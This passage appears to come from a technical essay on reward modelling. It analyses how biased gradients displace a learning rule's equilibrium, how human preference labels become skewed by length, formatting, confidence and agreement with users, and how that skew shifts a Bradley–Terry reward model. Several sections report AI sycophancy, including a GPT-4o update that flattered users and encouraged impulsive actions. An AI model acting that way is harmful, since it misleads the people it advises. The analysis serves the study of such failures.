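The displacement rule works well for a bias of 0.1, but at 0.38 it gives only half the true displacement. The left minimum disappears between 0.38 and 0.39, and the displacement becomes nearly six times as large.

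Removing the bias afterwards doesn't undo the damage here, because the parameter is already in the right-hand valley. It moves from 1.156 to 1 and stays there. The pump, by contrast, slowly returns to its target once the technician recalibrates the meter.

The jump could also be hard to spot in a real run. With a bias of 0.39, the net push near −0.577 is only 0.005, and the parameter needs about 30 units of clock time to get past that point. With step sizes of 1/n, this takes trillions of times as many steps as the parameter took to get there. Anyone who stopped the run earlier would find the parameter near −0.58 and might mistake that for the limit.

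A large enough bias can also make the parameter diverge. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*, give the example f(θ) = |θ|, where the pull towards 0 has size 1 at every distance. A constant bias of 0.9 leaves the equilibrium at 0, because the net drift still points towards 0 from both sides, but a constant bias of 1.1 sends the parameter to infinity.

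Tadić and Doucet's fourth assumption, that the parameter stays in a bounded region, excludes such runs. They also show that this assumption holds automatically if the loss has a lower bound, its gradient is Lipschitz everywhere and does not approach zero far from the origin, and the bias there stays below a fixed fraction of the gradient.

Their theorem doesn't cover |θ| anyway, because the function has a kink at 0. Many neural networks also have kinks because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bolte and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for losses with kinks. If the bias is below some threshold, the parameter ends up within C·η^ρ of the critical points, which generalize stationary points to functions with kinks. Their proof covers functions that can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities,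 and they note that it extends to some wider classes. It treats the errors as deterministic, but they expect the result to hold with zero-mean noise added, under the usual conditions.

### Choosing the tolerance first

*Analysis of gradient descent methods with non-diminishing, bounded errors* (Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar, 2017) proves that any tolerance for error in the limit allows some bias in the gradient. For every tolerance δ > 0, there is a threshold ε(δ) > 0 such that, if every gradient error is smaller than ε(δ), the parameter converges to within δ of the set of minima. The errors can follow any pattern within that bound, random or not.

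A tolerance of 0.1 allows a bias of 0.2 for the pump but only 0.001 for θ⁴/4. For θ⁴/4, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a bias of only 0.000001. The theorem covers both cases because it guarantees that a threshold exists without giving its value.

The proof relies on a result by Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin, which shows that if the rate of change in a differential equation can vary by up to ε, the set of chain-recurrent points can grow, but only slightly when ε is small. Tadić and Doucet used the same result for their Lipschitz case, so the two theorems have much in common.

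Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar need less smoothness, but they assume that all chain-recurrent points are minima. This assumption is strong because every stationary point is chain-recurrent, so a single saddle point or local maximum, such as the one at 0 in the double well, violates it. Without the assumption, the parameter still stays close to the chain-recurrent points, but some of these may be saddles.

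They prove that the parameter stays bounded, whereas Tadić and Doucet's main theorem assumes it. To do this, they extended the Borkar–Meyn test, which examines how the mean update behaves very far from the origin. A companion paper, *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar, 2016), allows zero-mean noise on top of the bounded error. According to that paper, earlier work on such gradient estimators could show convergence to a neighbourhood only with high probability, while the new theorem shows it with probability one.

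Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar also ran an experiment with quadratic losses in ten dimensions. They added the same error vector to the gradient at each of 1,000 steps and varied its size from 0.1 to 2, with 20 random losses for each size. The parameter ended about 0.0003 from the minimum for the smallest errors and about 0.1 for the largest. This is an easy test, since a quadratic loss of this kind has one minimum and the same curvature everywhere. For harder problems in which a setting controls the error, they suggest finding a suitable value for it by trial before the main run.

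### Input-to-state stability

Paul and colleagues start from a property that control engineers use to describe how a system responds to disturbances. A system is *input-to-state stable* if its distance from equilibrium always satisfies

distance at time t ≤ β(initial distance, t) + γ(ε)

where ε is the largest disturbance. The first term fades to zero as time passes, so the system eventually forgets where it started. The second term grows with the disturbance and is zero when there is none. For the pump, we can write out both terms:

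distance at time t ≤ e^(−2t)·(initial distance) + ε/2

The loss θ⁴/4 also has this property, with γ(ε) equal to the cube root of ε. Input-to-state stability guarantees a bound on the displacement that doesn't depend on the starting point, but as this example shows, the displacement need not be proportional to the bias.

Their first theorem concerns learning rules whose differential inclusion is input-to-state stable and whose parameter stays bounded. For any tolerance δ, if the bias is small enough, the parameter eventually stays within δ of the equilibrium. The proof divides the tolerance into thirds. Late in the run, the gap between the learning rule and the exact solution it tracks is less than δ/3. After enough time, the effect of the starting point is also less than δ/3. The bias must be small enough to keep γ(ε) within the remaining third.

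A second theorem shows that the parameter stays bounded if the mean update is Lipschitz everywhere and a suitable measure of distance from equilibrium grows like the square of the distance. The proof allows the bias to persist, but at one point assumes the bias is small.

For gradient descent, they add conditions under which the displacement does become proportional to the bias. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

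½·|∇f(θ)|² ≥ μ·(f(θ) − f*)

where f* is the minimum of the loss and μ is a positive constant. It means that the slope can't be small unless the loss is already close to its minimum. The other condition is that the loss rises at least as fast as r₁ times the squared distance from the minimum.

The loss keeps falling wherever the gradient is larger than ε. By the inequality, the gradient is larger than ε whenever the loss is more than ε²/(2μ) above its minimum, so the loss ends up within ε²/(2μ) of its minimum. The distance from the minimum is then at most ε/√(2μr₁). For the pump, with f = (θ − 5)², μ is 2 and r₁ is 1, so the bound is ε/2, which is exactly right. The loss θ⁴/4 has no bound of this form because no positive μ satisfies the inequality near 0.

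A double well can't be input-to-state stable around one of its minima, since a parameter that starts in the other valley stays there even without bias. Paul and colleagues nevertheless included one in their simulations, with the loss x₁⁴ − x₁² + x₂² + sin x₂. They estimated its slope by comparing noisy measurements of the loss on either side of the current point. After 100,000 steps with measurement distances of 0.05 and 0.1, the loss was within 0.007 of its minimum. With a distance of 1, it was 0.25 above. The hump between the valleys is also 0.25 above their floors, so that run probably ended near the hump. Measurements that far apart average over both valleys, so the estimated slope leads towards the point between them. The bias seems to have replaced both minima with a single one where the hump was.

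### Direction, destination and constants

All these bounds depend only on the size of the bias, so they don't show which way the parameter moves. In the double well, a bias of 0.39 to the right always leaves the parameter at 1.156 and an equal bias to the left always leaves it at −1.156, but the bound is the same for both. A preference for long answers and an equally strong preference for short ones could also give the same η while pushing the model in opposite directions.

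The bounds also don't identify which stationary point the parameter approaches. The bias of 0.39 moves the parameter from −1 to 1.156, which is only 0.156 from a stationary point. By Tadić and Doucet's measure, this error is smaller than the one at a bias of 0.38, where the parameter is still in its original valley but 0.37 from the nearest stationary point. Similarly, the bound on the loss keeps it close to its value at some stationary point, but that point could be a poor minimum or a saddle. Even two minima with the same training loss can correspond to models that behave differently.

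The constants are also too large to be useful. In Tadić and Doucet's proof, they depend on the largest gradient in the region Q, how quickly the gradient can change there, and the constants in Yomdin's theorem and the Łojasiewicz inequality. For the pump, with settings between 4 and 6, following the proof gives a gradient bound of about 32·η^(1/2). With a bias of 0.001, the bound is about 1, while the true gradient at equilibrium is 0.001. With a bias of 0.6, the bound is about 25, although the gradient never exceeds 2 in the region.

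There is no practical way to calculate the Łojasiewicz constants or the exponent r for a network with billions of parameters. The theorems show that a small enough bias can't ruin an otherwise sound learning rule, provided their assumptions hold, but we can't use them to tell whether a particular bias is small enough. Estimating the actual displacement requires the direction of the bias and the curvature of the loss along it. We can calculate both for a loss as simple as the Bradley–Terry loss on a few responses, but only if we know more about the bias than its size.

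## What makes a preference label skewed

If q is the probability that raters prefer the first response, and p is the target probability, the skew is

δ = q − p

We can estimate q by showing the same pair to many raters. If 70 out of 100 choose the first response, q is about 0.70, give or take 0.05. But no number of labels will give us p, so δ is undefined until the designer chooses whose judgement the model should learn.

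### Choosing a target

Suppose a user wants to leave a job to open a bakery, and asks a language model for its opinion of the business plan. The first response praises the plan, and the second points out that it leaves out the rent. If 70% of raters prefer the praise, the skew depends on the target:

| Target | p | Skew δ |
|---|---|---|
| What the same raters would choose after studying the plan | 0.45 | +0.25 |
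| What accountants would choose | 0.15 | +0.55 |
| What users in this position would choose a year later | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| What the average user would choose now | 0.75 | −0.05 |

These target probabilities are invented, but it's easy to imagine real ones differing this much.

The raters' considered view is what they would prefer, given their own values, if they weren't rushed or missing information. Nobody can observe this view directly, but a designer can give some raters more time and more facts and see how their choices change. However, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters have no settled preference on contested questions, and those raters' choices may depend on which facts they read first.

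Expert judgements are easier to collect, but an accountant may know whether a user's bakery will fail without knowing whether the user would rather try and fail than never try. Experts and ordinary raters may also respond to different qualities. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined ratings of 1,600 news summaries, which 16 systems produced from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The two panels' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.006 to 0.072).

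The crowdworkers weren't guessing, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it, while the experts' ratings differed clearly between systems. The experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, which may explain part of the difference, and the data don't show which panel was right.

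Most people probably want an adviser to serve their lasting interest. Evidence about that interest arrives late, if at all, and the advice can affect the evidence. A user who opened the bakery may look back on the same response differently from one who stayed in the job.

The average view of the population is the easiest target to estimate, because a designer can ask a representative sample of users. But this target includes any mistake that everyone makes, so skew can come only from unrepresentative raters or from asking them under different conditions.

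Any of these targets has to leave some room for disagreement, because the Bradley–Terry model can match a p of 1 only with an infinite reward gap. If the designer regards one response as simply correct, p is 1. A share of accountants or users normally lies between 0 and 1.

### Hard cases

Labels can be skewed because raters lack the facts. If raters can't tell which of two medical answers is correct and choose by tossing a coin, q is 0.5. If 95% of doctors would choose the correct answer, the skew is −0.45, even though the raters don't lean either way. Random flips of correct labels also pull q towards 0.5. Raters who can't judge the content more often go by something they can see, such as fluency, than choose at random. The skew then favours whichever answer has more of it.

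A rater who likes long answers may enjoy detail, or may use length as a sign of quality without reading closely. The labels look the same in both cases, but only the second kind is skewed relative to the rater's considered view, because that rater would choose differently after reading both answers properly. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the length of a response while keeping its content the same.

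When two groups disagree, the skew depends on how many raters come from each. If 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer the first response, and the groups are equally large among users, the population average is 0.55. With four in five raters drawn from the first group, q is 0.76 and the skew is +0.21. Recruiting equal numbers from each group would reduce the skew to zero, but the average would still differ from each group's own view, with a skew of −0.35 relative to the first group and +0.35 relative to the second.

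A tired rater's mistakes count as errors under most targets, but they don't necessarily favour any kind of response. If the rater starts clicking on the left every time, and the software places responses at random, long and short answers benefit equally. The labels become skewed towards longer answers if the rater instead starts choosing whichever answer looks longer.

Studies of fatigue have mostly measured how accurate or consistent labels are, which doesn't show whether fatigue pushes them in a particular direction. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students labelling the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs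 of the same label, a sign that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) singles out, as an extreme case, a worker who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly and then deteriorated sharply within the same session.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Even with a target chosen, estimating a q of 0.70 to within about 0.01 takes roughly 2,100 labels for a single pair, and most datasets have only a few labels per pair. Researchers therefore pool many pairs in which the two responses differ in some feature, and measure how often raters choose the response that has it.

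In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses to study length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. For every query, GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions reduces the chance that side effects of rewriting explain the result. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

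The study defines "skew" as the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with the added feature, rather than as a gap between two rates. People picked the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models picked it in 60.1% on average. People picked the version with added jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models picked it in 47.5%. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Across all five features, the models' "miscalibration rate", the share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority, was 39.4%.

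So people didn't prefer length for its own sake. The longer versions were mostly padding, which most people disliked. The reward models' preference for padding may come from their training data. Jargon is a clearer example. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon probably tends to accompany expertise in ordinary responses, but the rewriting added only jargon. A rater who chooses the more expert answer gives a sound label, but a reward model trained on that label may still learn to reward the jargon. Some of what looks like human bias in a reward model may therefore come from the model learning to reward features that merely accompanied what raters valued.

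The human majority is also an unreliable target for length. The study scores a three-to-nothing vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The average for length was 0.719, so only about one pair in six was unanimous. If three judges chose between two responses by coin toss, they would be unanimous on about one pair in four, although the study's judges could also answer "Tie".

To fix the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the models to keep preferring the chosen response. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration for length fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval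 from a 17.8-point fall to an 11.0-point rise.

For lists and agreement with the user, miscalibration rose by about 4 points, though these changes could also be due to chance. The new examples taught the models that a response with the feature is worse. But people liked lists, and the original models already favoured agreement less than people did, so the training pushed the models away from human preferences.

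Ordinary votes show how much presentation matters when nobody controls the content. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, so that each estimate allows for which models wrote the answers and for the other measured features. A difference of one standard deviation in a feature went with the following change in a response's chance of winning:

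| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |

If the designer's target gives no credit for bold text, an extra standard deviation of it adds a skew of about 0.026. But if bold text helps readers find what they need, some or all of that effect belongs in the target. The votes don't show how much. The estimated effect also depends on which other features the analysis includes. Bold text was associated with a 27% increase in odds when analyzed alone, but 19% after adjusting for other formatting.

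Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it measured ability better. The votes also don't show how users reached their decisions. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the website and its data, mentions that some voters may not read both responses carefully and that response speed may influence votes.

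Preference labels may also be skewed towards confident answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged a partner's moves in a puzzle from the partner's messages. Hedged messages lowered the partner's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and the share of correct moves people accepted from 79.0% to 73.7%. But people also got better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that a confident tone makes people trust even wrong answers more. None of this research involved preference labels, but raters who can't check the facts may well favour the more confident answer, even when the hedged one would serve them better.

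Labels from language models can skew the opposite way, toward hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore change the skew in the labels without removing it.

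Language models may also overvalue formatting. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time over 30 pairs, while four of the five language models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The study counts this difference as bias because it uses human preferences as the standard, but one of the two people gave answers indistinguishable from random clicking.

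### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward responses for agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines this bias as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, so it can lead raters to favour opposite answers to the same question, depending on the user's stance. A rater might find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief. The paper cites a 2024 result that people preferred responses matching the user's beliefs even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

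But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. It used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid, in three collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who had asked their own questions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

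The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

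Much of the apparent reward for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. For a designer who wants accuracy, those labels may not be skewed. The figures for invalid claims are better evidence of skew, and they vary widely. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement.

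*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid claims is consistent with this, but HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall. The datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of people labelling responses to their own prompts. The grading is also imperfect, although it matched human judgements on about 92% of examples in two checks.

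OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o partly because of a skewed preference signal. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

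Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Whether the thumbs-up ratings were skewed depends on the target. They may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but they were skewed if the target was long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and says the company will put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

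The incident doesn't show how large the skew was. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and said only that each change may have contributed. Training can also amplify a small preference for agreement.

### What raters believe and how they feel

Raters' expectations of the model can change their labels even when the responses stay the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of legal drives. One drive in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

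Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The result shows that beliefs can change preferences, but it doesn't show which group's labels were skewed.

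Dandekar and colleagues propose measuring skew against the labels that lead to the best-performing agent after training. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if training will produce an imperfect one, a rater should prefer the inland road. A rater who overestimates how well the car will drive may give a skewed label even if they correctly judge the drive in the video.

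They tried this in a small simulated world with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes acted at random. When half of its actions were random, labels that assumed a perfect agent led to an average score of −8.45, and labels that assumed the right amount of randomness led to −7.36. When only a tenth of its actions were random, though, the accurate assumption led to a lower score than assuming a perfect agent, 1.47 compared with 3.11.

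Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis concerns raters' emotional state. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that are slow to move on to practical advice. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing such a response by s, the skew is

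δ = f·s

For example, if strain affects 20% of labels and shifts the probability by 0.15, the skew is 0.03.

They have no direct evidence that this has happened in preference labelling. They rely on reports of distress among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of contractor. They make two testable predictions: the preference for validation should grow as a rater sees more distressing material, and it should appear mainly on prompts about subjects such as grief or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions. Testing the first prediction requires records of individual raters, which companies keep private. They also propose a pilot study using public models, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work and couldn't show that strain had caused any difference.

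### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree. If each of two raters independently chooses the first response with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The target probability p doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose p is 0.7, so raters without skew agree 58% of the time. If a shared preference for long answers raises q to 0.9, raters agree 82% of the time, so the skew makes the labels look more reliable. If a shared mistake lowers q to 0.3, agreement is 58% again, even though most raters choose the wrong response.

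Agreement can reveal errors that differ from rater to rater, such as the careless labels that the Setswana students may have given in later batches, but not errors that all the raters make. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high. In the news summaries, for example, the experts' average rating for coherence had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83, on a scale where 1 means no random error. A standard check would accept both panels, yet one panel's ratings tell a designer almost nothing about the other's. Narayanan points out that correcting for random error can't help, because the correction assumes that the raters are measuring the right thing.

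Raters who share working conditions can also make a skew harder to detect without making it smaller. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. If each rater gives one label, the 1,000 labels provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. An estimate of q near 0.5 then has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the skew of 0.03 in the earlier example.

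Testing a reward model on new labels from the same raters doesn't solve the problem, because the test can favour a model that has learned the raters' skew. Suppose 40% of the designer's target group would prefer the first of two responses, but 60% of the raters do. A reward model that ranks the pair as the designer wants will match 40% of the new labels, and one that has learned the skew will match 60%.

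OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. Users' approval had helped to train the update, and OpenAI then used approval to judge whether it was good. The expert testers instead judged the model's behaviour in conversation, and their doubts turned out to be right.

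## Where a reward model settles when its labels are skewed

Skewed labels shift a reward model's equilibrium the way a biased meter shifts the pump's. The size of the shift depends on the bias that the skew adds to the average update and on the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, both of which we can write down for simple reward models.

### The bias in the update

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, such as its length and the number of lists in it. Write φ(x, y) for the features and θ for the weights, so that r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). For a pair of responses, let X = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the feature difference. The update for one label y(n) is

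θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·(y(n) − σ(θ(n)·X(n)))·X(n)

Raters choose the first response with probability p + δ, so the average of (y − σ(θ·X))·X over all the pairs in the data is

E[(p − σ(θ·X))·X] + E[δ·X]

The first term is the mean update h(θ). It is zero at the target weights θ*, provided some set of weights reproduces the target probabilities. The second term is the bias:

b = E[δ·X]

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this term for labels from language models, and it takes the same form for human raters. Suppose raters choose the longer response 5 percentage points too often, and the two responses in a pair differ by 120 words on average. With length in hundreds of words, the bias in the length direction is 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06. The order of the responses doesn't matter, because swapping them changes the sign of both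 δ and X.

For a fixed set of pairs, b is the same at every θ, like the bias of the pump's meter. In a neural network, the gradient of the predicted reward gap replaces X and changes as the network learns, so b changes too.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so δ lies between −1 and 1, and b is at most the average size of X. If the feature differences are bounded, the theorems about bounded bias therefore apply to skewed labels without assuming anything more about the raters. But the bias need not be small. In the bakery example, the skew relative to accountants' judgement was 0.55.

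Skew can also cancel across pairs, as when raters slightly favour the left-hand response but the software places responses at random. Some cancellations depend on the mix of pairs. Suppose raters choose the longer response 10 points too often on casual questions and 10 points too rarely on technical ones. If half the pairs are of each kind, with similar differences in length, b is zero. If the developer then adds labels on casual questions until they make up 80% of the data, the average skew towards length becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

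Du and colleagues are concerned with fragile cancellations like this one, because developers often save money by labelling only the pairs they expect to be most informative. Checking a language model's calibration beforehand doesn't rule out such cancellations. The model is calibrated if, among all pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 70% of the time. Its probabilities could still be 10 points too high whenever the first response is longer and 10 points too low whenever it is shorter.

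### A model that can fit every pair

Now suppose the model can give every response its own reward. For a single pair with reward gap θ, the average update is q − σ(θ), which is zero when σ(θ) = q. The fitted gap is therefore log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the raters' probability, while the designer wanted log(p/(1 − p)). The table shows what a skew of 0.03 does to different pairs:

| Target p | Raters' q | Target gap | Fitted gap | Shift | Displacement rule |
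|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.94 | 3.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.969 | 0.999 | 3.44 | 6.91 | 3.46 | 1.00 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the first row and describe the shift as small for a single pair. The shift is nearly 30 times as large in the last row, although the model's predicted probability is wrong by 0.03 in both. This difference matters for policy training, which uses the rewards themselves, but can be ignored if the model is only used to predict raters' choices.

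The curvature for a single pair is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.50 to 0.03 at p = 0.969. When a preference is nearly certain, the predicted probability hardly changes as the gap widens, so matching a slightly higher q requires a much wider gap. The displacement rule, δ/(p(1 − p)), uses the curvature at the target and does not account for its further fall as the gap widens. The curvature rises as the gap narrows, so lowering q from 0.95 to 0.92 reduces the gap by 0.50, less than the rule gives.

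If p is 0.97, a skew of 0.03 makes q equal to 1. The average update is then 1 − σ(θ), which is positive at every θ, so the gap grows without limit. A skew of 0.03 is therefore enough to cause divergence here, whereas with the loss |θ| the parameter diverged only when the bias was larger than 1.

Shifts also add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a developer has six versions of an answer, each a little longer than the last and no better. Raters compare only neighbouring versions and choose the longer one 53% of the time. Each step adds 0.12 to the reward, so the longest version scores 0.60 above the shortest, and the model predicts that raters would choose it 65% of the time.

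Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a small change in one preference affects a model's prediction for a pair that nobody has compared. In their example, raters prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02. One trained model learns 0.9999 for the first pair and another learns 0.9801, each within about one percentage point of the raters' 0.99. Both learn 0.02 for the second pair. By the log-odds rule, the first model predicts that raters prefer A to B with probability 0.995, while the second predicts 0.50. (The paper gives 0.96 for the first model, but its formula yields 0.995.)

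Xu and Kankanhalli tested the theory on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using DPO to train it on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in that share sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some large jumps occurred where the theory doesn't predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli think the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation may be the cause.

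*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the log-odds rule to two groups of responses, those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. If some set of rewards reproduces all the raters' probabilities, the agreeing responses' average reward minus the correcting responses' average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one.

The average log-odds can favor one kind of response when the majority vote favors the other. Suppose that in 90% of pairs, raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. In the other 10%, where agreeing is dangerous, they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing responses have the lower average reward. A developer who measured only how often raters chose agreement would wrongly expect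 agreeing responses to have the higher average reward.

Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' probabilities, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted rewards then only approximate those probabilities, and the paper gives an example in which the fit reverses the sign of the average gap. A reversal is impossible if the average log-odds exceeds ε/(m(1 − m)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting the probabilities and all the probabilities lie between m and 1 − m. Near-certain preferences also make the sign harder to guarantee, because they require a smaller m, which raises this threshold. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.21 if m is 0.05 and 1.01 if m is 0.01.

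All these calculations assume that each pair has enough labels to estimate q accurately. With only one label per pair, the recorded share is always 0 or 1, and a model free to fit each pair separately would push every gap towards infinity. Reward models can do better because they share parameters across pairs, so labels on one pair affect the rewards of similar responses in other pairs.

### Random flips

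Suppose raters click the wrong button on 10% of labels, at random. They then choose the first response with probability

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

| Target p | Raters' q | Target gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Random flips are a bias in the technical sense because they make the average label wrong, even though nobody leans towards either response and each mistake is independent of the others. The skew is 0.1 × (1 − 2p), which is −0.06 when p is 0.80, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. A rater who clicks on the left response in a fifth of all pairs without reading has the same effect, if the software places responses at random.

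Mistakes count purely as noise only if they are centred on p, as they would be if half the raters chose the first response with probability p + 0.1 and the other half with probability p − 0.1.

Flips do much less harm than a directional skew because they only pull each gap towards zero. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the response that the target favours still wins the comparison. This may be why neural networks cope fairly well with random errors, since a classifier only has to put the right answer first. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which substantial random corruption of the labels reduced networks' performance only moderately, while systematic errors caused a directional error that standard training didn't remove.

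Label flips can also change how a reward model ranks responses that nobody compared directly, because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, as the table shows. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, which puts A 4.60 above B. C beats D, and D beats B, each with probability 0.90. Each of these gaps is about 2.20, which puts C 4.39 above B, so A should rank above C. After 10% of labels are flipped at random, A is only 2.11 above B, while C is 3.03 above B (two gaps of about 1.52). C now ranks above A, even though every direct comparison still has the right winner.

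This can't happen if raters compare every response with every other equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their share of wins, and a uniform flip rate leaves that ranking unchanged. A developer who knows the flip rate can also solve the equation above for p and undo the shrinkage.

### A model with a limited set of features

With a weighted sum of features, the displacement rule becomes

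d ≈ M⁻¹b, where M = E[p(1 − p)·X·Xᵀ]

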